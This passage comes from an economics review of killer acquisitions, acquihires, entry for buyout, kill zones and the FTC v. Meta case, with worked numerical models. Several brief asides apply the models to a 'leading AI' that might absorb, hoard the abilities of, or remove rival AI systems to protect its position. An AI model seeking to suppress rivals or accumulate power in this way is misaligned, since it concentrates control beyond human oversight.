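They also counted a project as discontinued if its owner abandoned the original disease and moved the drug to another. This matters for cases like Synacthen, which Mallinckrodt later tested in muscular dystrophy. Cunningham and colleagues would count such a trial as a sign that development is continuing, even if the drug no longer threatens the buyer's main business.

Buccirossi and colleagues found 6,315 deals and had enough information to analyse 3,193. Only 240 of these brought together drugs for the same disease with the same mechanism. In 183 of the 240, at least one of the overlapping drugs was later discontinued, and in 89 there was no clear technical or safety reason. Buccirossi and colleagues say these 89 deals deserve further scrutiny. The 89 are 37% of the deals with an overlap but less than 3% of the deals analysed. Only about 17 were mergers or acquisitions.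 The rest were mostly licences and research agreements, so a count of company takeovers may miss many of the deals worth examining.

The 37% is not an estimate of how many deals were meant to kill a project, because most drug projects fail and a company may drop one for commercial reasons unrelated to the deal. Buccirossi and colleagues tried to narrow the group with a statistical model, then had experts examine about half of the deals one by one, using company announcements, trial records and the trade press. The experts could confidently rule out only a few, mainly ones where the drug turned out to be still in development. For most of the others, they could not tell whether the deal was a killer acquisition. Buccirossi and colleagues concluded that public information is usually not enough and that an investigator would need the companies' internal documents.

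They do see their findings as broadly in line with those of Cunningham and colleagues. At least among mergers and acquisitions, the suspicious deals more often involved drugs in late stages of development and markets with few competitors. They also cite an earlier study for the Commission, by Informa Pharma Consulting and Szücs (2020), which found that a project was more likely to be discontinued if it overlapped with one of the buyer's.

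### When overlap helps a project survive

Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, followed 1,345 diabetes drug projects between 1997 and 2017, of which 144 changed owners. They measured overlap between drugs in the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, but also measured how similar the text of the projects' patents was. This let them distinguish drugs that would compete with each other from drugs that rely on similar science.

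When the two companies' projects were close in both respects and the buyer already sold a diabetes drug, an acquired project was less likely to end than a similar project that nobody bought. The buyer's own projects were also less likely to end, and both companies' projects led to more follow-on patents. Malek and colleagues take this as evidence that the buyers were combining the two firms' knowledge. So overlap alone is a poor sign that a buyer intends to shut a project down.

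None of the buyers behind this result was a market leader in diabetes drugs. A smaller firm loses less revenue when a new drug succeeds, so the result does not rule out that dominant firms buy competing projects to shut them down. The sample also had only 144 acquired projects, all for one disease, so it is hard to say how widely the pattern holds.

Malek and colleagues also found that projects were more likely to end after a purchase by a company with no diabetes research of its own. Such a company would usually have had little in that market to protect, so an acquired project can be more likely to end even when killing it would bring the buyer little benefit. The buyer may have lacked the expertise to continue, or lost interest.

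### Technology companies

Much of the public concern is about Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which made 855 acquisitions between their founding and August 2020, according to figures that Barnett cites. They have closed many of the companies they bought. Tim Wu and Stuart Thompson wrote in *The New York Times* in 2019 that Facebook had bought and shut down 39 companies, though they added that Facebook may have made many of these purchases simply to hire talent.

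A product's closure is even weaker evidence of motive in software than in drugs. When Facebook bought the shopping site TheFind in 2015, it shut the site but kept some of the staff and built TheFind's recommendation technology into its own service. A database that tracked only the site would count the deal as a termination.

Barnett reviews several attempts to find killer acquisitions among these companies, and they turn up very few:

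- The Israel Competition Authority examined 21 purchases of Israeli startups and found no sign that the buyer had ended the technology in 17 of them. The other four were purchases of staff or patents.
- Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, started with 409 purchases and looked for startups that were related to the buyer's core business and cost more than $100 million. Eleven qualified, and almost all of those seemed to have another purpose, such as entering a new market.
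- Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch studied 175 companies bought between 2015 and 2017 and identified one potential killer acquisition.

These studies are weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests. A search that starts with expensive deals will miss startups bought cheaply before anyone else noticed they were a threat, and most of the unreported purchases the FTC counted cost $25 million or less. The economist John Yun, who is also sceptical of the killer acquisition theory, noted that none of the studies he reviewed had a control group. Without one, we can't tell how many of the startups would have closed anyway, or how many would have become serious competitors.

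It is also harder to tell which startups compete with the buyer, because a product that complements the buyer's own may later threaten it. Several of the studies treat startups with complementary products as harmless. Netscape's web browser ran on Microsoft's Windows and made it more useful, but in the 1990s the US government argued in court that the browser could eventually weaken Microsoft's hold on operating systems. Microsoft didn't buy Netscape, but a purchase would have looked like adding a complementary product.

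Killer acquisitions are still likely to be less common in software than in pharmaceuticals. A drug patent is hard to get around, so buying one project can keep a treatment off the market for years. Barnett points out that software companies can often build a similar product without infringing a patent, so a buyer may pay to close one startup and soon face another, like the monopolist in Vickers's example with several patents. If the same holds for AI, the value of shutting down a newcomer would depend on how easily someone else could build a similar system.

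## Buying a competitor to use what it has

In most startup purchases, the buyer does not kill a competing project, even in the drug industry, where the evidence for killing is strongest. More often, the buyer uses some of the startup's people or technology in its own business. This can produce something neither firm could have made alone, and it can also remove a competitor. Many purchases do both, which makes them harder to judge than Questcor's purchase of Synacthen.

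### Synergistic and cooptive acquisitions

Lemley and Wansley contrast cooptive acquisitions with synergistic ones, in which the buyer uses the startup's staff and assets more productively than the startup did.

Their favourable example is Cisco, which dominated the market for computer networking equipment in the 1990s and had a 65% share in routers for local networks. The technology was changing quickly, and Cisco could not try every plausible idea itself. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for part ownership, backed startups that tried different solutions. Cisco then bought the startup whose solution worked, at a premium high enough to justify the investors' risk, and used its sales network to bring the product to market faster than the startup might have.

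Lemley and Wansley accept this example but point out that the startups did the inventing and Cisco supplied the customers. A purchase like this works best when the product is almost finished and a small firm would struggle to sell it. If the startup still has to turn a breakthrough into a product, or choose among several uses, the buyer makes those decisions after the purchase. The replacement effect can then change the project's direction even if the buyer doesn't want to stop it.

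Lemley and Wansley also distinguish synergy from funding. A large company can pay for a startup's growth, but so could a bank, a private equity firm or the stock market, and the startup would then remain a competitor. Google built Docs, Sheets and Slides from several startups it bought, and Barnett counts the combined package as a synergy. Lemley and Wansley agree that the programs work better together, but doubt that only Google could have combined them. Their test is hard to pass, because one can usually imagine another buyer. But a benefit that another buyer could have provided is a weak reason to let the dominant firm buy the startup.

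### Investment, access and regulation

Buying a startup is the last of four tools in Lemley and Wansley's account of co-optation. The first is investing in one. Alphabet's venture fund managed more than $8 billion by early 2024, and Microsoft's had made about 285 investments since 2016. A startup may reveal its plans when it asks for money, even if it gets none, because venture investors do not usually sign confidentiality agreements. An investor with a seat on the board also learns about the startup's finances, technical progress and important hires, and can steer it towards products that complement the investor's own. Directors have a legal duty to the startup, but the other directors rarely want to sue a company that might later buy it.

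The second tool is access to data and networks. According to documents leaked from a lawsuit, a Facebook manager proposed sorting app developers into existing competitors, possible future competitors and companies with compatible business models, and restricting their access to data accordingly. Facebook gave user data to Amazon, which advertised on Facebook, but cut off the startup MessageMe once it grew enough to look like a competitor. Cutting off other companies makes a network less valuable, so an incumbent has reason to do it selectively.

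The third is regulation. In 2019 Facebook began running full-page newspaper advertisements calling for governments to regulate the internet. Lemley and Wansley think such appeals are partly self-interested, because a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a startup. Rules based on existing products may also shut out a startup with a different design.

Lemley and Wansley concede that a company with no wish to suppress competition would also invest in promising technology, control its data, lobby governments and buy startups. These actions are consistent with co-optation, but they don't show that any particular deal was co-optive.

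### Instagram

Instagram launched in 2010 as a photo-editing app with a social network attached, and Facebook bought it in 2012. Earlier that year, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed its chief financial officer, David Ebersman, about buying apps of this kind. He wrote that they were small, but "could be very disruptive to us" if they grew. Ebersman suggested that one reason to buy them could be to "neutralize a competitor". Zuckerberg replied that this was among the reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Defends Strategy Behind Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*.

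Zuckerberg also argued that other startups would not simply take Instagram's place, because people had a limited number of ways to interact on a social network and a company that had won with one of them was hard to displace. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Bought Instagram To Neutralize A Competitor, Emails Show* quotes him as writing that a purchase would give Facebook "a year or more" to add Instagram's features before anyone else approached its scale.

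Zuckerberg then wrote again to say that the purchases would give Facebook the people and time to bring the companies' innovations into its core products, and that he had not meant it would buy them to stop them from competing. BuzzFeed News says he sent this correction 45 minutes later, while Lemley and Wansley say he sent it the next morning; both could be right if he was writing around midnight. But on the day of the Instagram deal, he privately told another colleague that Instagram had been Facebook's threat, and added, "The thing about startups though is you can often acquire them." When a government lawyer asked him about the emails in court in 2025, Zuckerberg said that the "neutralize" reading mischaracterised them and that they came from an early stage of his thinking (Fortune, 2025).

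The correction is weak evidence that competition played no part, especially given the later message. But it describes a real plan that is compatible with the first email, since Facebook could remove the threat from Instagram by taking over the features and people that made it threatening.

After the purchase, Facebook kept Instagram running and added private messages, posts that disappear after 24 hours and, later, short videos. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) quotes testimony that the app had signed up most Americans by 2025. This growth is good evidence that Facebook didn't buy Instagram to shut it down. It is much weaker evidence of synergy, because Instagram was already growing quickly and nobody knows how large it would have become on its own, or how many users it would have taken from Facebook.

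The sale was voluntary, but Systrom was not interested when Zuckerberg first proposed it. He asked Matt Cohler, a board member and early Facebook employee, whether Zuckerberg would "go into destroy mode if I say no". Cohler answered "Probably", then said Facebook would likely do so either way, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). The article gives the eventual price as $715 million.

A threat of this kind can make a startup cheaper to buy. In the worked example above, an entrant with a development cost of 10 would not sell for less than 12.5, its expected profit on its own. If it thought the incumbent would fight hard enough to halve its profit from a successful product, its expected profit would fall to 0.5 × 22.5 − 10 = 1.25, and it would accept any price above that. An incumbent that is good at blocking startups may therefore find them easier to absorb.

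### The judgment in FTC v. Meta

The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. At the end of 2020 the agency sued, alleging that Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) had used the two purchases to keep a monopoly. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case* that a loss could have forced the company to give up both apps.

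To win, the FTC had to show that Meta held monopoly power and had gained or kept it by some means other than outcompeting its rivals. Boasberg decided the case on the first point alone. The statute the FTC relied on lets it seek a court order against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg concluded that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly now, whatever its position in 2012 or 2020.

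The answer depended on which apps compete with Meta's. The FTC argued for a market in "personal social networking" that contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Boasberg found that the apps had changed too much for this definition to hold. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on each app watching videos, as they did on TikTok and YouTube.

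With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market. Without YouTube, the FTC's expert put the share at 54%, and an estimate for 2022 had been 58%. Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75%.

The judgment therefore leaves open whether buying Instagram harmed competition. The FTC said in January 2026 that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026), and it still maintains that Meta kept its position by buying its most significant competitive threats. The FTC's main argument, Koenig reports in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026), is that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued. The appeal was still pending in early October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses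 To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Facebook still faced a new rival after buying Instagram. According to the court, TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, six years after that purchase, and became what Meta considers its fiercest competitor. This is hard to reconcile with Lemley and Wansley's claim that no company has threatened the technology giants with a new technology in twenty years. They also cite Reels, Meta's short-video copy of TikTok, as copying that had not worked very well. By January 2025, Americans were spending most of their time on Instagram watching Reels. Meta was still losing market share, but copying TikTok had worked better than they suggested.

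### When the buyer drops its own project

In a killer acquisition, the buyer ends the startup's project. *"How Tech Rolls"* (Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti, 2020) describes a "reverse" killer acquisition, in which the buyer keeps the startup's product and abandons its own competing project. Customers then have one product when they might have had two.

Facebook's purchase of Instagram may be an example. Zuckerberg testified that Facebook had been building its own camera app and that he thought Instagram was better at it, "so I wanted to buy them" (quoted in Fortune). This reasonably answers the charge that he bought Instagram to get rid of it. It also suggests that without the deal, Facebook might have kept developing a competing app, much as it later built Reels to compete with TikTok.

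Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti think these cases are more common in technology than killer acquisitions. Large platforms have the money and skills to enter neighbouring markets, and their internal documents often compare the costs of buying and building a product. Latham, Tecu and Bagaria reached a similar view in *Beyond Killer Acquisitions*, the Charles River Associates study of 409 technology purchases.

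British regulators have considered this possibility in several cases. When PayPal bought iZettle, which handled card payments for small shops, the regulators asked whether PayPal would otherwise have developed a similar service. They asked a similar question about Amazon's investment in the food delivery company Deliveroo, and they approved both deals. Charles River Associates, where Caffarra worked, advised on these cases.

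Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti argue that a second company building the same product has value even if it looks wasteful, because firms improve their products when they fear that a rival will overtake them. They allow for exceptions, such as a merger that makes research much more efficient. A harder problem is proving what the buyer would have done without the acquisition. Buyers will insist that they would never have built the product themselves, and their internal documents reveal less once lawyers start to vet them.

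A leading AI that could quickly develop a newcomer's abilities on its own would save little by absorbing the newcomer, though it might still want to remove the threat.

### Buying staff to keep them from a rival

In 2010 Facebook bought Drop.io, a popular file-sharing startup, promptly closed it and gave its chief executive a new job. Lawyers and economists call this an acquihire, a purchase made mainly to hire the startup's employees. Critics of stricter merger rules often treat acquihires as harmless. *Startup Acquisitions*, by the economists Benkert, Letina and Liu, uses a model to show when acquihires are wasteful.

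One of the model's two competing firms discovers the startup, which is in an unrelated market, before the other does. That firm knows how useful the startup's staff would be to its own business, but not to its rival's.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each firm earns 100 and the startup earns 20. The first firm is a poor match for the staff, so hiring them would raise its profit by only 10. It would have to pay at least 20 for the startup, a loss of 10. But if the rival turns out to be a good match and hires them, the first firm's profit will fall to 60. Buying the startup is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival is a good match is at least

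10 / (100 − 60) = 25%.

If the chance is higher than that, the first firm buys the startup and puts its staff in jobs where they produce less than before. Benkert, Letina and Liu call this talent hoarding.

The problem is worse when a firm acquires people than when it acquires technology. If the firm can't use a patent well, it can license the patent to a rival that can, and both firms gain. But it doesn't own its employees, so it has no comparable way to sell their work to the firm that would use it best. It can only try to keep them from leaving for the rival.

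Hoarding becomes less attractive if the startup can bargain. Suppose the startup earns 20 alone and a well-matched rival would gain 50 from hiring its staff. If the startup expects to receive half of the extra 30 from such a rival, it will ask the first firm for more than 20, and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. Hoarding is also less likely if both firms discover the startup at the same time, and it disappears as the number of competitors grows very large.

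In the model, a dominant firm with a challenger has more reason to hoard than two equal firms do, because it has more to lose. A monopolist that faces only possible entrants has less reason to hoard. By the same logic, a leading AI would have the most reason to hoard a newcomer's abilities if a second strong AI could use them, and little reason if it had no serious rival.

An investment that comes with the right to block a sale to competitors can serve the same purpose as buying the whole startup. In the model, such investments waste less talent than full purchases but happen more often.

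Benkert, Letina and Liu do not measure how common talent hoarding is, but they think it may have contributed to the 2022 layoffs at technology companies. A firm that hired people partly to keep them from a rival has less reason to keep paying them once a downturn makes them less useful to that rival.

### Staff departures and promises of autonomy

Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, argues that the best indicator of a buyer's intent is what it does with the engineers and technology it acquires. This is more informative than whether the buyer closed a product, but it can still mislead, because an honest attempt at integration can fail.

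*Startup Acquisitions* cites two studies, by Ng and Stuart (2021) and Verginer and colleagues (2022), which found that employees who arrive through an acquihire leave at a higher rate than ordinary hires. They may prefer working at a startup, or the buyer's plans may not suit them. These departures reduce what the buyer gains from the startup's skills, but they do not bring the startup back as a competitor.

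Those who stay may find it hard to continue their old work. Lemley and Wansley write that these employees now report to managers who want to please existing customers, and that cautious executives can veto their projects. Instead of a stake in the startup, they hold shares in a much larger company, and their work hardly affects the share price. Some founders, newly rich, stay only until they receive the rest of their payment.

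Some buyers try to avoid these problems by running the startup as a semi-autonomous unit, with its own brand and pay tied to its own results. Lemley and Wansley doubt that a buyer can credibly promise autonomy. The buyer has good reason to offer independence before the sale, to win the founders' agreement. But if the unit later starts to build something that would displace the buyer's main product, the buyer's executives will have strong reasons, and the power, to stop it.

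Sellers can try to protect themselves by setting terms before the sale. When Google and Facebook were competing to buy DeepMind, its founders reportedly demanded that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board govern its development. Terms like these protect sellers better if a court will enforce them. An AI that agreed to join a more powerful one in return for some independence would need another way to enforce the agreement.

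Lemley and Wansley say that a wealth of evidence shows large companies resisting disruptive units in this way. They cite a figure that 70% to 90% of acquisitions fail, but acquisitions fail for many reasons. A case in *Startup Acquisitions* illustrates the problem better. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, bought the mapping app Zenly and left it largely independent. More than 15 million people were using Zenly every day when Snap shut it down because it thought the app was unlikely ever to make much profit. Snap does not seem to have been suppressing a competitor, but as the owner it could still end Zenly's independence whenever it chose.

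## Whether buying rivals brings more rivals

A dominant firm that pays well for startups gives people a reason to start more of them. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that a firm can have reason to enter a market where it would lose money by competing if it expects to be bought. But purchases can also discourage new rivals, because each one may strengthen the incumbent and make it harder for the next challenger to raise money. Economists disagree about which effect is larger, and the answer seems to depend on who is buying and how much of the gain the startup gets.

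### Entry for buyout

Rasmusen gives a worked example in a later textbook chapter, *Entry* (1999). The market price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. A firm pays 10 to build each unit of capacity, 10 more to produce each unit of output, and a fixed cost of 601 if it stays in the market. An incumbent with no rivals would build capacity for 40 units and sell them at 60 each, for a profit of 999.

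A firm that entered would do best to build 30 units of capacity, at a cost of 300. The two firms would then each sell 30 units at a price of 40 and earn 299 before paying for capacity. The entrant would lose 1, so it stays out.

This changes if the incumbent can buy the entrant. A single owner of both firms would cut sales from 60 units to 45, raise the price to 55 and earn 1,424 before the cost of capacity. If the two firms competed, they would earn 598 together. The purchase therefore creates a gain of 826. If the firms split it equally, as Rasmusen assumes, the incumbent pays 299 + 413 = 712 for capacity that cost the entrant 300. The entrant makes a profit of 412, so it enters.

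The incumbent expects this and cannot prevent it by building more capacity, so it builds only 30 units itself. The table shows what each firm then earns after paying for its capacity, compared with a market that nobody can enter.

| Outcome | Price | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 60 | 999 | 0 | 999 |
| Entry and competition | 40 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
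| Entry and purchase | 55 | 412 | 412 | 824 |

The industry's profit falls from 999 to 824, but the incumbent loses much more because the entrant gets half of what remains. In this example, customers gain more from the lower price than the firms lose, even though a quarter of the capacity is idle. Rasmusen notes that the overall effect could be harmful with other figures.

The incumbent would like to announce that it will never buy an entrant, but the entrant has no reason to believe the threat. Once the entrant has built its capacity, the incumbent earns 299 if it refuses to buy and 1,424 − 712 = 712 if it buys, so keeping its word would cost it 413.

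Threatening a price war does not help the incumbent much either. It can build spare capacity in advance so that a price war costs little extra, but it still gives up its monopoly profit while it fights. If both firms lost the same amount in the war, an equal split of the gain would still give the entrant 712. The threat lowers the acquisition price only if the entrant would lose more than the incumbent, as Instagram's founder may have feared when Facebook first approached him.

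Entry for buyout becomes less attractive when many other firms could also enter. The incumbent pays 712 because the purchase restores its monopoly. If another entrant would soon replace the first, the incumbent gains little from the purchase and will offer little, so no firm wants to enter first. Rasmusen found that the presence of several incumbents can have the same effect. Neither condition deters an entrant that expects to profit by competing. In the example, the entrant is only 1 short of breaking even, so even a very small premium would bring it in.

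The risk that firms will enter a market in order to be bought out by the incumbent is therefore greatest when only a few could enter. The same might be true for a leading AI if people could build new AI systems in order to be paid off.

### A reputation for fighting

An incumbent that expects to face many entrants over time has another option, which is to fight the early ones in order to frighten the rest. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 when this can work. In Rasmusen's version of their model, an incumbent has a shop in each of many towns, and a rival can enter the towns one after another. These are the profits in a single town:

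| | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 100 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent shares the market | 40 | 50 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | −10 | 0 |

In the last town, the incumbent will share the market, because 50 is better than nothing and it has no later towns to protect. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the second-to-last town would not deter anyone from entering the last. The same reasoning applies to the town before that, and to every earlier town. If everyone is certain of the incumbent's motives, it never fights and rivals enter every town. Economists call this the chain-store paradox.

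Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the incumbent is of a type that always fights, for example because its manager enjoys driving rivals out. An ordinary incumbent then has a reason to fight too, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. A fight costs it 50, and it gains 50 in every later town where an entrant stays away as a result.

The doubt can be very small. Suppose a different firm considers entering each town. With these profits, an entrant stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least 80%. In the last town only a true fighter would fight, so the entrant stays out only if it is at least 80% sure that it faces one. With two towns left, an ordinary incumbent will sometimes fight as well, so the entrant stays out if it is at least 64% sure. Each additional town left multiplies this threshold by 0.8. If entrants start out thinking there is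 a 1% chance that the incumbent is a true fighter, they stay out until only 20 towns remain, however many there were to begin with.

Rasmusen points out that a single rival is even worse off if it can return later to the towns it skipped. It never reaches the last few towns, where the incumbent would give in, because the incumbent always has other towns left to protect.

A reputation for price wars may still not deter an entrant that expects the incumbent to buy it. To deter that entrant, the incumbent needs a reputation for refusing to buy. In the earlier example, a refusal costs 413, while keeping an entrant out of another similar market is worth 999 − 412 = 587, so a refusal is profitable if it deters even one later entrant. But an incumbent that has already bought dozens of startups would have trouble building such a reputation.

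### Free riding and hold-out

Buying one entrant is easier than buying a whole industry. The economist John McGee wrote in 1958 that, without legal restraints, anyone could monopolise an industry by buying its firms and paying the owners with a share of the monopoly profits. But in *Mergers for Monopoly*, a 1984 working paper from the FTC's economics bureau, Mackay argued that this plan would often fail even with no antitrust law and no possibility of new entry.

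The main obstacle is free riding. A merged firm raises the market price by producing less. Any firm that stays out gets the same higher price and can produce as much as it likes, so it earns more than each firm inside. An owner who expects the merger to succeed will therefore not sell for less than an outsider would earn, and the merged firm never makes enough to pay every seller that much.

In Mackay's model, a buyer that starts with no firms cannot profit, but one that already owns several can, because the higher price also makes those firms more valuable. It still earns less profit per firm than the owners who sold to it or stayed outside.

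The buyer could try to stop free riding by making its offer conditional on every owner accepting. But then each owner can veto the deal, which gives each a reason to hold out for the better price that the last sellers can get.

Buying in stages also causes owners to hold out. Once the buyer owns some of the firms, it gains from buying more, and it has to pay more for them because prices in the industry have risen. Owners who foresee this will wait for the later rounds. Mackay suggested that the buyer could promise to pay early sellers the difference if it later paid anyone a higher price. A second round would then be too expensive for the buyer, so owners could believe there wouldn't be one. A legal limit on market share might help the buyer in the same way, since everyone would know roughly where it had to stop.

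Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, concluded that a firm can buy its way to a monopoly only in an industry with few firms. In the textbook market used earlier, a monopolist earns 1/4, two competitors earn 1/9 each, and three earn 1/16 each. With two firms, one can afford to buy the other. With three, the buyer would gain 1/4 − 1/16, or 27/144, by becoming a monopolist. But if one of the other two owners refuses to sell while the other sells, the one who refuses will own one of the two remaining firms and earn 1/9. Each owner therefore wants at least 1/9, and the total of 32/144 is more than the buyer would gain.

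If one owner agreed to sell first for only 1/16, the total price would be 25/144 and the purchase would be profitable. Kamien and Zang later found that buying firms one at a time can succeed with three firms but not with more. Prokop (2005), in *Monopolization Through Acquisition*, doubts that it would work even with three, because identical owners have no obvious way to decide who sells first and gets less.

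In Prokop's own model, each owner sells with some probability and otherwise refuses. At an interest rate of 5%, the buyer's expected gain is about 4.2% of its firm's initial value if it makes a single offer to both owners. If it can keep making offers, the expected gain falls to about a third of 1%, because owners who refuse know they will get another chance to sell. The ordinary costs of arranging a merger could easily exceed that.

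These models describe industries of established firms that sell the same product. When a technology company buys a startup that has few customers so far, the market price does not rise much, so other startups have less to gain by waiting. Mackay also assumed that owners who refused to sell could stay in business undisturbed. If the buyer can credibly threaten to drive them out, they will sell for less. Free riding and hold-out are therefore most likely to protect a group of similar rivals that the buyer cannot easily harm.

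### The kill zone

In Rasmusen's model, the startup's value as an independent firm does not depend on whether people expect it to sell. Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan (2020), in *Kill Zone*, argue that a digital platform's value does depend on this. A new platform needs early adopters, such as app designers who rewrite their apps to run on it. If they expect the incumbent to buy the platform soon, they can skip that work, because the incumbent will probably build the new features into its own product and existing apps will work with them. With fewer apps, the new platform attracts fewer customers, so it is worth less as an independent firm and the incumbent can buy it for less.

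Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform costs 45 to build. It would be worth 50 on its own if app designers expected it to stay independent, but only 20 if they expected a sale, because they would then hold back. A sale creates a gain of 30, which the buyer and the founders split equally. If app designers didn't hold back, the founders would get 50 + 15 = 65 and would build the platform. Because app designers do hold back, the founders would get only 20 + 15 = 35, which is less than the cost, so they don't build it. If the law prevented a sale, they would build it, because it would be worth 50.

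The founders would do better if they could promise never to sell. Zingales and colleagues suggest this may be one reason founders insist on their independence and keep voting control. But the promise is hard to believe, because the efficiency effect lets the incumbent make them a tempting offer.

To test the idea, Zingales and colleagues tracked venture capital investment after major purchases by Google and Facebook. Over the next three years, investment in similar startups fell by more than 40% relative to the software industry as a whole, and the number of deals fell by more than 20%. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Rajan and Zingales work, investment grew by more than 40% after purchases by other companies.

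The results were similar when Zingales and colleagues left out the closest substitutes for the acquired company. They did this to test a simpler explanation for the fall, that investors had backed several startups in the hope that Google would buy one of them, and the rest lost their likely buyer once Google had chosen. But the evidence comes from only nine purchases, and Google and Facebook may have bought when interest in a product was already near its peak. Zingales and colleagues say it would be premature to base antitrust policy on this evidence.

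Larger studies have reached opposite conclusions. In *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) matched 2,023 American startups that other companies bought between 2014 and 2016 with similar startups that stayed independent. They then used company descriptions to find other startups in the same line of business. After a purchase, average venture capital funding for startups in that line of business tripled, and the chance that a new one would raise money rose by almost 7%. The effect was strongest where few startups already existed, which is consistent with investors taking a purchase as a sign that a neglected area is promising.

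Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between purchases by the five technology giants and purchases by others. But the giants made only 1.42% of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020, so the study may have had too few of their deals to detect a difference. Jin worked full-time at Amazon from 2019 to 2020, and both Jin and Wagman have consulted for companies the study covers.

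Koski, Kässi and Braesemann (2026), in *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups*, studied acquisitions by the technology giants across 742 product markets in the United States and Europe between 2003 and 2021. They found that these acquisitions reduced both the entry of new companies and the venture capital available in the markets concerned. They used the same database of startups as Jin and colleagues, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of buyers and the method of comparison. The study by Koski and colleagues is the more direct test of what happens when a dominant technology company makes an acquisition.

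Eisfeld (2024), in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. More than 90% of successful venture-backed startups in business software end in a sale to another company instead of a stock market listing. The hope of a sale therefore attracts entrants, whoever the buyer is. But a purchase by a large company in the same industry can also create a stronger competitor for the next startup, while a purchase by an investment firm or a manufacturer usually does not. Eisfeld found that entry fell after major purchases by large companies in the same industry but not after the others.

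Eisfeld then modeled how startups decide whether to enter a market and simulated two policies. Blocking every startup acquisition reduced entry by 8% to 20% in markets where startups had little to gain from competing. Blocking only purchases by large companies in the same industry raised entry by more than 4% in the affected markets, assuming those purchases caused the fall in entry that followed them. Eisfeld calls the second result suggestive. If it is right, startups as a group benefit from having many possible buyers, but not from having the dominant firm among them.

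### What kind of rivals it brings

The prospect of a sale can also change what startups build. In *Startup acquisitions and merger policy*, Teh and Wang argue that the idea of "entry for buyout", in which startups enter a market in order to be bought, is only partly true, because a more disruptive product does not always create a larger gain from a sale. The gain is the merged firm's profit minus the combined profit the two firms would earn as competitors. A more disruptive product takes more from the incumbent, but it may also earn the startup so much on its own that merging adds less.

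In the invented example below, the startup gets half of the gain from a sale.

| | Cautious product | Disruptive product |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the merged firm | 110 | 115 |
| Incumbent's profit if they compete | 70 | 40 |
| Startup's profit if they compete | 20 | 60 |
| Gain from a sale | 20 | 15 |
| What the startup gets from a sale | 30 | 67.5 |

Suppose the disruptive product costs 39 more to develop. A startup that cannot sell itself would choose the disruptive product, since 60 − 39 = 21 is more than the 20 it would get from the cautious one. A startup that can sell itself would choose the cautious product, since 67.5 − 39 = 28.5 is less than 30. With other figures, the prospect of a sale would favour the disruptive product, so the theory does not establish whether allowing sales encourages or discourages disruptive products. Teh and Wang wrote their review as part of a research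 collaboration with Amazon, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind this argument.

They also point out that other startups will respond to what the buyer does with its purchase. These startups may invest more if the buyer is likely to shelve the product, because they will face less competition, and may move elsewhere if the buyer is likely to develop it. So an incumbent that kills what it buys may attract more new rivals than one that integrates it. A model in *Are start-Up acquisitions by dominant firms driving innovation or killing competition?* (2026) fits this pattern. In the model, when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, the incumbent can deter entry by buying a startup and adding the innovation to its own product, without needing to kill it.

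### Innovation now and later

If purchases strengthen the incumbent, their effect on innovation can change over time. Denicolò and Polo (2023), in *Acquisitions, innovation and the entrenchment of monopoly*, model an industry in which a new inventor improves the product each period and the incumbent can buy the inventor's firm. Some customers are captive, meaning they will not switch to a new firm but will accept the new product if the incumbent sells it. The larger the share of captive customers, the less an inventor can earn without selling the firm.

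Let m be the captive share of customers and a the inventor's share of the gain from a sale. Of the other customers a firm serves, a fraction k become captive in the next period, and a fraction s of those already captive remain so if the incumbent has bought the inventor. Future profits count for d times as much as present ones. The size of the improvement that the inventor chooses to make is

without acquisitions: (1 + dk)(1 − m)

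with acquisitions: (1 + dk)(1 − m) + a(1 + ds)m.

The extra term is the entry-for-buyout effect. The incumbent can sell the new product to captive customers whom the inventor could not reach, and the inventor gets part of the proceeds. Acquisitions therefore lead to larger improvements for any given share of captive customers. But they also increase that share, because the incumbent keeps its old customers and adds new ones.

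Denicolò and Polo illustrate this with k = 0.75, s = 0.95, d = 0.95 and a = 0.45, starting with half of all customers captive. At first, improvements are 50% larger if acquisitions are legal. In the long run, they are about 7% smaller, and 94% of customers are captive, compared with 43% without acquisitions.

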